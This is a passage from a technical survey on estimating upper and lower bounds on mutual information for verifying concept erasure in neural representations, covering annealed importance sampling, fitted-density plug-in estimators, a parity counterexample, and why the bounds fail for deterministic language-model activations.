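2. Add (1/T) ln p(z|s) to a running total.
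3. Raise β by 1/T and move s with a random step that leaves the new π_β unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total has T terms.

The exponential of the total is an unbiased estimate of p(z), so the total underestimates log p(z) on average and gives an upper bound on I(S;Z). The reverse procedure starts from a sample from p(s|z), moves back towards p(s), and gives a lower bound. Such a sample is usually hard to obtain, but here we already have one if we generated z by first drawing s, because that s is a sample from p(s|z).

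The forward bound is valid as long as the random steps leave π_β exactly unchanged. Exploring π_β badly only makes the bound looser. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the total from a single run exceeds the true ln p(z) by more than b nats is at most e^(−b), which is under 1 per cent for 5 nats.

The gap has a simple form if every step gives a fresh, independent sample from π_β, an idealisation known as perfect transitions. The identity

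$$\ln p(z) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\left[\ln p(z|s)\right] d\beta$$

expresses ln p(z) as the area under a curve, and the curve never falls, because a higher β favours sources that explain z better. The forward procedure approximates the area with T rectangles whose heights come from the left edges, and the reverse procedure uses the right edges. The two totals therefore differ by 1/T times the curve's overall rise, which is the sum of two KL divergences:

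$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p(s|z)\,\|\,p(s)) + \mathrm{KL}(p(s)\,\|\,p(s|z))\Big).$$

Brekelmans and colleagues prove this for any starting distribution and any finite T. Earlier work had shown it only in the limit of many steps.

In the test case, the two divergences add up to exactly 1 nat when averaged over z, so the bounds are 1/T apart:

| Steps T | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
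|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.388 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.342 |

Annealing has no advantage here, since the leave-one-out bound also reaches 0.340 with 100 other samples, but it helps when the mutual information is larger. For Poole and colleagues' 20 correlated normal coordinates at 10 nats, the two divergences add up to 34.4 nats. With perfect transitions, about 344 annealing steps bring the bounds within 0.1 nats of each other, whereas the leave-one-out bound needs a batch of about 2.4 billion samples for an error of 0.1 nats.

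The penalty is linear in the two divergences but not necessarily in the information. The second divergence can be far larger than the first because it grows when sources that are plausible in general are almost impossible given z. For the same 20 coordinates with 100 nats of information, the two divergences sum to about 440,000 nats.

### Experiments on image generators

Brekelmans and colleagues tested these bounds on image generators, namely VAE decoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The source is the code given to the generator, drawn from a known normal distribution, and Z is the resulting image. The image has a density given the code only if the output includes noise, so for their models with 20-dimensional codes, they added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel.

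The table compares three methods on generators trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The number after each model type is the code dimension. Importance sampling used a million samples, either from p(s) or from a trained normal proposal. Annealing started from p(s) and used 30,000 steps for MNIST and 100,000 for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the lower and upper bounds in nats.

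| Generator | Sampling from p(s) | Trained proposal | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VAE 2 | 9.09 to 9.09 | 9.09 to 9.09 | 8.98 to 9.09 |
| MNIST, VAE 10 | 13.82 to 376.89 | 34.10 to 34.22 | 34.21 to 34.21 |
| MNIST, VAE 100 | 13.82 to 2,247.73 | 58.35 to 83.39 | 80.78 to 80.84 |
| MNIST, GAN 100 | 13.82 to 114.01 | 16.98 to 58.04 | 26.47 to 26.52 |
| CIFAR-10, GAN 10 | 13.82 to 710,511.63 | 30.73 to 73.36 | 71.87 to 73.98 |
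| CIFAR-10, GAN 100 | 13.82 to 1,903,854.50 | 33.81 to 5,271.56 | 480.26 to 488.07 |

Sampling from p(s) works for the two-dimensional code. For the others, the lower bound from this method stays at ln 1,000,000, or 13.82 nats, and the upper bound is far too high. With annealing, the upper and lower bounds are at most 8 nats apart for every generator in the table. For the last generator, Brekelmans and colleagues calculate that ordinary importance sampling would need at least e^460 samples to match the annealed lower bound.

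The case for annealing is weaker if only the upper bound matters. With a trained proposal, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 73.36 nats for the ten-dimensional CIFAR-10 GAN, slightly better than annealing's 73.98. It took about 45 minutes for a million samples, compared with 12 hours for annealing. On MNIST, the times were 35 minutes and 8 hours. But the trained proposal failed badly on the 100-dimensional CIFAR-10 GAN, and its lower bound was too low to show whether the upper bound was any good, a check that annealing does provide.

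The gap between the annealed bounds was also smaller than the formula predicts. With one sample from p(s), the bounds for the last generator are about 9.9 million nats apart, so 100,000 evenly spaced steps should leave a gap of about 99 nats. The measured gap was 7.8 nats. The formula is for a single chain with evenly spaced steps, while the experiment used uneven steps and 12 chains for each image (48 on MNIST).

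For the upper bound, Brekelmans and colleagues recommend running several independent forward chains and averaging their estimates of p(z) before taking the logarithm. Because chains can run in parallel but the steps within a chain cannot, they suggest adding chains until the hardware is fully used, then using the remaining time for more steps.

These figures come from small batches of generated images, 128 for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10. They are good evidence that the bounds can be tight for these images, but weaker evidence about the average over all images a generator can produce.

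### When annealing gets stuck

Perfect transitions are hardest to approach when p(s|z) has several separate clusters, for example because quite different codes could have produced the same image. Random steps rarely cross the nearly empty space between clusters, so a chain that enters one cluster tends to stay in it.

Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, study this problem without assuming perfect transitions. They prove that the computation sufficient for a given accuracy depends on the path's "action", which measures how far and how fast probability has to move along it. For a target made of two bell curves a distance m apart, they show that the action of a commonly used path grows at least as fast as

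$$m^4 e^{m^2/40}.$$

Near the end of the path, probability has to shift from one cluster to the other across the gap. The formula gives an upper limit on the computation needed, so a large action removes the guarantee but does not prove that annealing must fail.

Their experiments show that annealing can fail even in two dimensions. On a mixture of four normal distributions, it estimated the normalising constant, which plays the role of p(z), at 20 per cent of its true value. The standard deviation across runs was below 0.1 percentage points, so agreement between runs did not indicate accuracy. An error of this size would raise an upper bound on mutual information by about 1.6 nats, making it looser but still valid. A reverse run would help reveal the problem. Its average cannot fall below the true ln p(z), so the forward and reverse totals would differ by at least 1.6 nats on average.

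Guo and colleagues propose using a different path, also used by diffusion models, that gradually turns the target into pure noise. The path's action grows only modestly with the target's complexity. One version of their method estimated the constant for the four-part mixture at 1.00 times the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.09. But the intermediate distributions on this path have no explicit formula, so the method must estimate them. For two of the four versions, the guaranteed limits on computation grow exponentially with the dimension. Both test problems were two-dimensional, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a 100-dimensional code.

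### Why annealing needs the full joint density

The bounds in the earlier sections need p(z|s) and samples of the source. Annealing also needs the density p(s), at least up to a constant factor, because its random steps depend on how plausible each candidate source is. The product of the two densities is the joint density p(s)p(z|s).

An image generator meets this requirement because its designer chose the distribution of the codes, but a stochastic encoder does not because the density of its inputs is unknown. Brekelmans and colleagues say that their methods cannot directly estimate the information between real data and its code. A researcher could substitute a generative model of the inputs, but the result would bound the information for inputs drawn from that model.

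Annealing doesn't help for a concept label with a few values, even though p(c) is easy to estimate. It requires a known p(z|c), and when p(z|c) is known, the finite sum already gives I(C;Z) without a gap.

Brekelmans and colleagues' method for an unknown conditional density, MINE-AIS, gives a lower bound. It trains a network to score pairs of source and representation, then uses annealing to evaluate the bound that those scores define. On an MNIST VAE with a 20-dimensional code, MINE-AIS gave 57.7 nats, while annealing with the known density put the true value between 65.11 and 65.17. On the corresponding GAN, MINE-AIS gave 40.8 nats, compared with a true value of about 53.5.

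The output of MINE-AIS is easy to misread because annealing again produces a lower and an upper figure, but both estimate the learned lower bound. For the VAE, they were 57.72 and 57.74, more than 7 nats below the true mutual information.

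## What happens when the conditional density is estimated?

The upper bounds described so far need the true conditional density p(z|s). If it is unknown, a researcher can fit a model of it to samples and use the model in the formula. This plug-in estimate can be above or below the mutual information. For a concept label, the most natural plug-in estimate is always a lower bound, like the one from a probe.

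### The plug-in identity

Let g(z|s) be the fitted conditional density and r(z) the density that stands in for the marginal. Multiplying and dividing by the true densities inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{g(z|s)}{r(z)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|s)}{p(z)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|s)}{g(z|s)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}\right].$$

The first term on the right is the mutual information and the other two are KL divergences, so

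$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{g(z|s)}{r(z)}\right] = I(S;Z) - \mathbb{E}_{p(s)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z|s)\,\|\,g(z|s))\big] + \mathrm{KL}(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)).$$

We call the two divergences the conditional error and the marginal error. A poor fit to the conditional density lowers the estimate, and a poor fit to the marginal raises it. If g is the true conditional density, the conditional error is zero and the formula reduces to the rate.

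*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) derives this identity for experiments where we can sample from the likelihood but not evaluate it. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (Li, 2026) proves it for any distribution of the source, as long as the samples used to evaluate the formula are independent of those used to fit the densities.

The two-Gaussian test case, where the true mutual information is 0.337 nats, shows errors in both directions. In the table, N(±1, 2) means the fitted density for each label has the right mean but a variance of 2 instead of 1.

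| Fitted conditional g | Marginal r | Conditional error | Marginal error | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(±1, 1), the true one | N(0, 2) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.347 |
| N(±1, 2) | N(0, 2) | 0.097 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| N(±1, 2) | N(0, 1) | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.403 |
| N(0, 2) for both labels | N(0, 2) | 0.347 | 0.010 | 0 |

The second and third rows use the same fitted conditional. The estimate in the third row is above the truth only because its marginal is worse.

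The plug-in estimate is an upper bound exactly when the marginal error is at least as large as the conditional error. Each error is a cross-entropy minus an entropy. Held-out data can estimate the cross-entropies, but checking the condition also requires the difference between the unknown entropies h(Z) and h(Z|S), which is the mutual information itself.

*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* also proves that the estimate is off by at most the sum of the two errors, and trains both densities by maximum likelihood to reduce that sum. But the sum contains the same unknown entropies. In the test case, the density N(±1, 2) has a cross-entropy of 1.516 nats, but someone with only samples doesn't know that the lowest possible value is 1.419. Comparing several models on held-out data shows which fits best, but not how far the best one is from the true density.

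### A fitted mixture gives a lower bound for a concept label

When the source is a concept label C, a researcher can fit one density g(z|c) per label and average them to get the marginal:

$$r(z) = \sum_c p(c)\,g(z|c).$$

This looks like the finite sum that gives I(C;Z) exactly when the densities are known. With fitted densities, it gives a lower bound. To see why, use Bayes' rule to turn the fitted densities into a classifier:

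$$q(c|z) = \frac{p(c)\,g(z|c)}{r(z)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{g(z|c)}{r(z)} = \frac{q(c|z)}{p(c)}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{g(z|c)}{r(z)}\right] = H(C) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(c|z)\right] = I(C;Z) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(c|z)\,\|\,q(c|z))\big] \le I(C;Z).$$

The middle expression is H(C) minus the classifier's cross-entropy, which is the lower bound a probe gives. The density models together are therefore a probe, however elaborate they are. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* proves the same result differently, using the lower bound behind MINE.

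In the test case, fitting the conditional densities N(±1, 2) and using their mixture as the marginal gives an estimate of 0.286 nats. Fitting a variance of 0.2 instead gives the classifier 1/(1 + e^(−10z)), which is the overconfident probe from the first section, and an estimate of −0.180 nats.

The proof assumes that the label frequencies p(c) are exact. Estimated frequencies can raise the result above I(C;Z), but by no more than the KL divergence from the true frequencies to the estimated ones. With a two-valued label and 10,000 samples, this divergence averages about 0.00005 nats.

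Fitting r separately does not solve the problem. If r fits the marginal at least as well as the mixture does, the estimate is no higher than the mixture's and is still a lower bound, as with N(0, 2) in the second row of the table. The estimate can exceed the truth only if r fits worse than the mixture, which the researcher already has. A deliberately bad r would raise the estimate, but the researcher could not tell whether it had risen enough to exceed the truth.

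### Leave-one-out estimates with a fitted density

With a fitted density, the batch average in the leave-one-out bound approaches the mixture of the fitted conditionals as K grows. The proof above also works for a continuous source, with an integral in place of the sum over labels. So as K grows, the leave-one-out estimate falls towards a lower bound on the mutual information.

The table repeats the earlier leave-one-out calculation for the test case and adds a column for the fitted density N(±1, 2).

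| Batch size K | True conditional (nats) | Fitted conditional (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 0.458 | 0.332 |
| 101 | 0.340 | 0.288 |
| Limit | 0.337 | 0.286 |

With the fitted density, the estimate passes the true value between K = 4 and K = 5 and then moves away from it.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the fitted version remains an upper bound if the conditional error is no larger than the average marginal error of the batch mixture. They conclude that a good enough fit preserves the bound. This can be true for a fixed batch size, but a large enough batch breaks the condition for almost any imperfect fit. The conditional error is the KL divergence between the true and fitted joint distributions of S and Z. As the batch size K grows, the marginal error approaches the KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions of Z alone. Discarding a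 variable cannot increase a KL divergence, so in this limit the condition can hold only if the two errors are equal.

### The parity example

A fitted density can miss a concept completely. Suppose Z is one of the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), chosen with equal probability, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The label C is the sign of the product of the point's coordinates before the noise is added, so it is + for the first two points and − for the other two.

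The noise almost never moves an observation near the wrong point, so Z determines the label and I(C;Z) is 0.693 nats to three decimal places. A normal density with independent coordinates is a common choice to fit to each class because it needs only a mean and a variance per coordinate. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01 in each coordinate, so the two fitted densities are identical.

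The mixture of two identical densities is the same density, so every log ratio is zero and the plug-in estimate is 0 nats. The leave-one-out estimate is also zero for batches of any size. Using a standard normal r instead gives about 0.00005 nats. More data would not help, because these are the values for a perfect fit within the chosen family.

In the identity, the conditional error is 3.922 nats and the marginal error is 3.229 nats. Both are large, and their difference of 0.693 nats cancels all of the mutual information.

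Equal class means also leave no direction in which Z is correlated with the label. LEACE, the linear erasure method from the first section, removes such directions, so it would return the representation unchanged. A linear probe would do no better than guessing, but a small nonlinear network could learn to multiply the coordinates and recover the label almost perfectly.

The example is artificial, but the problem can also arise after real linear erasure. LEACE makes the class means equal by design. If a researcher then fits a normal density to each class with a shared covariance matrix, the densities coincide and the plug-in estimate is zero, however much information about the concept remains in the representation.

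Normal densities with a separate full covariance matrix for each class capture the opposite correlations in this case, and their mixture gives 0.693 nats. But they fail when the same construction uses three coordinates and the label is the sign of the product of all three. The classes then have the same means, variances and pairwise correlations, so the fitted densities are again identical. A low estimate may therefore mean that the concept is gone or that the model family cannot represent it.

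### The simulations of 2020

In 2020, Cheng and colleagues tested upper bounds that use a fitted conditional density on Poole and colleagues' problem with 20 correlated normal coordinates. They set the true mutual information to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats and trained on 4,000 batches of 64 samples at each level. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted the mean and variance of a normal density for the representation given the source. In a second version, they multiplied the representation by an invertible matrix and cubed each coordinate, which leaves the mutual information unchanged but makes the true conditional density non-normal.

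In the CLUB paper's experiments, the lower bounds were mostly below the true mutual information, while the leave-one-out and CLUB estimates were above it. The paper takes these overestimates as support for its theory. CLUB had the lowest bias, and the leave-one-out estimate was slightly worse. The rate with a standard normal marginal was so far off that the paper reports it in the supplement.

But an accurate conditional density would have made CLUB much worse. For this problem, CLUB with the true density equals

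$$20\left(e^{I/10}-1\right),$$

which is 4.4 nats when the mutual information is 2, and 34.4 nats when it is 10. InfoNCE, one of the lower bounds in the comparison, cannot exceed ln 64, or 4.16 nats, so at 10 nats it is at least 5.8 nats too low. CLUB with the true density would be 24.4 nats too high. The fitted version could have the lowest bias only if the fit was poor.

The network's size also suggests a poor fit. With CLUB, it had 15 hidden units, so its predicted means could vary in at most 15 directions, while the true mean varies in 20. The fitting error lowered the estimate, partly cancelling the upward error from CLUB's looseness. This cancellation may be useful in an estimator, but it does not show that the result is a bound.

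Cheng and colleagues do acknowledge that a fitted density removes the guarantee. Their argument is that a good fit makes up for this. If the conditional error is at most ε, they prove, the fitted CLUB is either an upper bound or within ε of the true value. The plug-in identity gives a similar statement:

$$I(S;Z) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{g(z|s)}{r(z)}\right] + \varepsilon.$$

This is correct, but a researcher needs a value for ε, which depends on the unknown density. The argument for a small ε assumes that the true conditional density is normal with unit variance, so that the network has only the mean to learn, and lets the number of samples go to infinity. The shape of the density is therefore assumed to be known. In the parity example, where the assumed shape is wrong, ε is 3.9 nats even with unlimited data. For a balanced two-valued concept, the sum of the estimate and ε must be below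 0.693 nats to improve on the trivial bound.

Their other experiments measured how well the estimates worked as training penalties. One task was to classify images from a new domain, such as handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, using labels only from the original domain. The method splits each image's representation into a content part and a domain part and penalises the information they share. No conditional density is known here, so every upper bound used a fitted one. The table shows accuracy on the new domain after training on ordinary MNIST digits.

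| Penalty | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, trained on the original domain only | 59.9 |
| Rate, fitted conditional | 76.4 |
| Leave-one-out, fitted conditional | 76.2 |
| NWJ, a lower bound | 83.3 |
| InfoNCE, a lower bound | 85.5 |
| MINE, a lower bound | 88.4 |
| CLUB, fitted conditional | 93.7 |

CLUB did best, but all three lower bounds beat the other two fitted upper bounds. In the MNIST bottleneck experiment, where the encoder's density was known, CLUB had a slightly lower error rate with a fitted density (1.10 per cent) than with the true one (1.12 per cent). Cheng and colleagues suggest that noise from the approximation helped the network generalise. A penalty can therefore work well without being a valid bound, so good results in training are weak evidence about how much information remains.

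### What recent density-based estimators guarantee

Researchers have since replaced simple normal densities with much more flexible models, which reduces both errors. The estimates are more accurate as a result, but they can still be above or below the true mutual information.

Small values of mutual information, which matter most for erasure, have been especially hard to estimate. In 2019, Song and Ermon tested estimators on images and found that generative approaches, such as fitting separate models to the joint density and the two marginals, did poorly when the mutual information was low. These approaches failed two basic checks: the estimate should be zero for independent variables, and processing a variable should not increase the estimate.

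One remedy is to fit both densities with the same network, in the hope that their errors cancel. Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, do this with a normalising flow. The full network models the conditional density, and switching off the connections from the source turns it into a model of the marginal. They tested it on normal variables with 20 to 100 dimensions and 32,000 to 128,000 training samples. With cubed data, two separate flows had a larger bias when the mutual information was near zero. The shared network avoided this problem but still underestimated larger values. The estimate is guaranteed to converge to the truth with enough samples and a large enough network. The method assumes continuous variables, and they leave discrete ones, such as a concept label, to future work.

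*FMMI* (2025) uses flow matching, which learns a velocity field that gradually moves samples from one distribution to another. One version moves samples from the marginal distribution to the conditional, and another moves independent pairs to the joint distribution. Both versions estimate mutual information from how much the learned flow expands or compresses volume. They are equivalent in theory but behave slightly differently in the paper's experiments, which is expected because both depend on a learned approximation.

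In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) separate each variable's distribution from the dependence between the two variables. They first use flows to transform each variable to a uniform distribution. The joint density of the transformed variables, called a vector copula, then contains all the mutual information. They fit this density with a mixture of simple copulas and choose the number of components using held-out data.

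They prove that the estimate converges if the flows can represent any density, the mixture has enough components and the data are unlimited. Their error formula has the same structure as the plug-in identity. A poorly fitted copula lowers the estimate, while imperfectly uniform marginals raise it. If the marginals are exact, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true mutual information.

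They also tested it on language-model embeddings of movie reviews, using 4,000 pairs compressed to 16 dimensions. For true values of about 2.1, 0.9, 1.5 and 0.2, the estimates were 2.01, 0.83, 1.22 and 0.19. These are good estimates, but all four are below the true values, and showing that a concept is gone requires an upper bound.

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) avoid density estimation, which they describe as an unsolved problem for high-dimensional or complex distributions. They train a network to predict mutual information directly from samples, using 625,000 synthetic datasets for which the true value is known. The network also predicts quantiles, which give an uncertainty interval. In their tests, on 10 to 500 samples with 2 to 32 dimensions, it was much more accurate than existing methods and the intervals were well calibrated. In exchange, they explicitly give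 up universal guarantees. The intervals are calibrated on average over a collection of synthetic distributions, so an upper quantile is not an upper bound for a particular network's representation.

Li's estimator comes closest to what erasure needs, because it has a guarantee for a finite number of samples. It fits both densities with triangular transport maps, which turn a complicated distribution into a simple one by transforming one coordinate at a time. With N training samples and M separate evaluation samples, Li proves that, with high probability, the estimate is within a margin of the truth that shrinks in proportion to

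$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} + N^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

where d is the total number of dimensions of the source and the representation, and α measures how smooth the conditional density is. Adding the margin to the estimate would give an upper bound that holds with high probability. The source does not need a density of its own, so the theorem also covers a concept label coded as a number.

This does not contradict the impossibility result in the first section, because the theorem adds assumptions that samples cannot confirm:

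- The representation lies in a bounded region, rescaled to a unit cube, and its conditional density has known upper and lower limits there, with the lower limit above zero.
- The smoothness α is greater than d/2.
- The family of maps contains the true one.

The margin also includes constants that depend on these limits, but Li gives no numerical values for them. Li tested the theory with a one-dimensional source and a one-dimensional representation, and the errors shrank at the predicted rates. With the training set fixed at 5,000 samples, more evaluation data reduced the error only to a floor set by the fitted densities.

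The assumptions are much harder to meet for a neural network. For a label and an activation with 768 coordinates, d is 769, so the density would need hundreds of bounded derivatives. The lower limit on the density is a problem even in two dimensions. In the parity example, the density midway between the four points is positive but more than 10^42 times smaller than at the points, and the constants in the margin depend on how small it gets.

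## Why do the bounds fail for deterministic activations and a concept label?

Erasure methods usually edit activations that a network computes without any randomness. The concept then affects the activation only through the input:

$$C \to X \to Z = f(X).$$

In a collection of biographies, C could be the gender of the person described, X the text, and Z the vector that a language model computes at the last token (a word or piece of a word). If an erasure method edits this vector, f includes the edit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes the same chain, because an erasure function has to work on new texts without a concept label.

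A bound on I(C;Z) could use three conditional distributions: p(z|x), p(z|c) and p(c|z). The argument that none of them gives a useful upper bound has four premises:

1. Given the input, the activation is a single point. The upper bounds on I(X;Z) are therefore infinite, or at least as large as the entropy of Z, which is far above H(C).
2. Nobody can evaluate p(z|c), because that takes the probability of each input among the inputs with that concept.
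3. The distribution p(c|z) would give I(C;Z) exactly, but it is what a probe estimates, and the estimate gives a lower bound.
4. Counting how often each activation occurs cannot replace the missing probabilities.

If all four are true, none of these bounds can put I(C;Z) below the trivial bound, H(C).

### Premise 1: given the input, the activation is a single point

For a fixed input, f always returns the same vector, so p(z|x) puts all of its probability on f(x), which we can find by running the network. But a single point has no volume, so the probability per unit of volume there is infinite.

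The rate of a Gaussian encoder grows without limit as its noise shrinks. For an activation with 768 coordinates, every tenfold reduction in the noise's standard deviation adds about 1,768 nats. A deterministic activation has no noise, so its rate is infinite for any continuous q.

A better q cannot fix this if the input is continuous, because the mutual information is itself infinite. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Z = X. The first decimal digit of Z gives ln 10, or 2.303 nats, of information about X, and every further digit adds the same amount, so the total is infinite. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that I(X;Z) in a deep network is infinite for almost every choice of weights if part of the input's distribution has a continuous density. Their theorem covers sigmoid,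 tanh and leaky ReLU activation functions, but not ordinary ReLU, which maps every negative number to zero and can therefore leave only finitely many distinct activations. They credit Saxe and colleagues (2018) with an earlier version, which required the activation itself to have a continuous distribution.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the infinity is an idealisation. An activation with 768 coordinates of 16 bits each has at most 12,288 bits of entropy, or about 8,517 nats. Text is also discrete to begin with. In the discrete case, q can assign a probability to each possible activation instead of a density, and the rate becomes

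$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln q(f(X))\right] \ge H(Z) = I(X;Z).$$

The bound H(Z) is finite and valid, but too large. For 10,000 equally likely texts, each with different activations, H(Z) is ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, far above the 0.693 nats of entropy in a balanced two-valued label.

The other bounds fare no better. The table shows what they give for K inputs whose activations all differ.

| Bound | Result for a deterministic activation |
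|---|---|
| Rate, continuous q | Infinite |
| Rate, q a probability for each activation | At least H(Z) |
| Leave-one-out upper bound | Infinite, because no other input in the batch could have produced the activation |
| Contrastive lower bound | ln K |
| Pairwise formula on the K inputs | ln K, which is not an upper bound for the population |
| Annealed upper bound | Infinite, because a randomly drawn input almost never produces the activation |

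Annealing cannot be gradual here, because raising a probability of 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged.

Studies of how networks train ran into the same problem. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first gain and then lose information about their inputs during training. They had computed the information after dividing each neuron's output into bins. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that the dataset had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true information was constant at ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, for almost any weights. When they made the bins smaller, the curves flattened towards this value. The original curves rose and fell because the activations of similar inputs moved apart and then clustered, which put more of them in the same bin.

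A bound through I(X;Z) could help only if I(X;Z) were below H(C), so an activation would have to retain less than one bit about the whole text. Erasure instead aims to preserve as much other information about the text as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that a perfectly erased representation can retain up to H(X|C) nats about the input, and treats reaching that maximum as the goal. With 10,000 equally likely texts split evenly between two concept values, H(X|C) is ln 5,000, or 8.52 nats. An ideal erasure method would therefore leave I(C;Z) at zero and I(X;Z) at 8.52 nats, and any upper bound through the input would be at least 8.52 nats.

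Subtracting the part that has nothing to do with the concept does not work either. For discrete activations,

$$I(C;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z|C),$$

and a chosen q gives an upper bound on the first term. The second term needs a lower bound, which samples cannot provide when the entropy is large. A thousand texts without a repeat look much the same whether they come from a few million equally likely texts or from 10^90. They can certify an entropy of around 14 nats at most, so if the texts have hundreds of nats of entropy, the difference is hundreds of nats too high.

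Using an earlier layer as the source instead of the input doesn't help, because Z is a fixed function of that layer too. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of an activation, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of those rounding errors. The premise therefore holds for the activations that erasure methods edit.

### Premise 2: nobody can evaluate the density given the concept

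Using the concept as the source avoids the point mass, because many different texts share each concept value. For discrete inputs, the distribution is

$$p(z|c) = \sum_{x:\,f(x)=z} p(x|c).$$

A researcher can easily sample from the distribution of activations z for biographies of women by picking one such biography and running the network. Evaluating that distribution at a given z requires finding every text that produces z, then adding up the probabilities of those texts among all biographies of women.

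The first step is easier than it seems. A researcher who computed z from a known text x already has one of the texts that the sum runs over. If no other text produces the same activation, p(z|c) equals p(x|c).

The difficulty is in the second step. A biography that a person wrote has some probability of occurring among biographies of women and some probability of occurring among biographies of men, but nobody knows either number. The probabilities are known only if the researcher generated the dataset from a model that specifies them. A language model trained on each group of biographies could estimate them, but fitted conditionals of this kind give a lower bound on I(C;Z).

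With continuous inputs, the density p(z|c) may not exist. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons lie on a surface of at most 784 dimensions. That surface has no volume in the 1,000-dimensional space, so the activations have no density there.

Theoretical work on erasure often avoids this problem by assumption. *MUtE* requires the activations for each concept value to have a continuous density that is positive everywhere. It acknowledges in a footnote that texts actually map to isolated points, and assumes these have been smoothed with something like kernel density estimation, which replaces each point with a small bell curve. Its result about perfect erasure therefore applies to the smoothed distribution. Smoothing also makes the distributions for different concept values overlap, even if the original points did not.

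### Premise 3: the reverse conditional is what a probe estimates

As the first section showed, I(C;Z) can also be calculated from p(c|z) and the label frequencies, so knowing p(c|z) would make all the other densities unnecessary. For a label with a few values, p(c|z) is only a few probabilities for each activation, which is much simpler than a density in 768 dimensions.

But a probe only approximates p(c|z), so by Pimentel and colleagues' identity it gives a lower bound on I(C;Z). An upper bound requires showing that no function of Z can predict the concept better than some limit. Training more probes cannot show this, because a better one may always exist.

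A researcher could avoid this only by knowing p(c|z) from how the data were generated. If a program assigns C to each activation with a known probability, then p(c|z) is known and so is the mutual information. But with real concepts, such as gender or race, the label describes the text's subject and the activation comes later, so how the data were generated doesn't tell the researcher p(c|z).

### Premise 4: counting does not work for long texts

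Z is in fact discrete, because text is discrete and computers store activations as finite strings of bits. Each activation therefore has a probability rather than the density assumed so far. The usual way to estimate a probability is to count, and counts for every pair of label and activation would give an estimate of I(C;Z) directly from its definition.

This works for very short texts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) gives the vocabulary of the language model Mistral-7B as 32,000 tokens, so a researcher could collect many examples of each one-token text and count their labels. But there are about a billion possible two-token texts and about 10^90 possible 20-token texts. Most of the 20-token texts are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the texts in any dataset.

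In a sample where every activation occurs once, each activation has exactly one label. An estimate based on counts therefore treats the label as determined by the activation, giving zero for H(C|Z) and H(C) for I(C;Z). Labels assigned by coin toss would give the same result.

Grouping similar activations into cells makes repeats more common. The table shows the average estimate from 10,000 samples when the cells are equally likely and a balanced two-valued label is independent of Z, so the true mutual information is zero.

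| Number of cells | Average estimate of I(C;Z) (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 |

With 100 cells, the sampling error is small, but grouping can only lose information, so the count estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, as a probe does. With a million cells, grouping loses little information, but the estimate is close to H(C) whatever the true mutual information is.

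Only very coarse grouping produces repeated activations in a wide layer. Goldfeld and colleagues recorded just the sign of each neuron's output in an MNIST image classifier. The entropy of these sign patterns was about 9.21 nats in every layer they measured. This is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of images, so nearly every image had its own pattern.

### Do language models ever merge two texts?

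The counting argument concerns samples, not whether any two texts share an activation. A deterministic activation can lose information about the text only if some texts do. Parts of a language model merge different vectors. For example, layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size. This gave reason to expect that some texts would share an activation.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this almost never happens in decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. Different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability 1, under these conditions:

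- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that includes the GELU activation function but not ReLU.
- Training starts from random weights drawn from a distribution with a density.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

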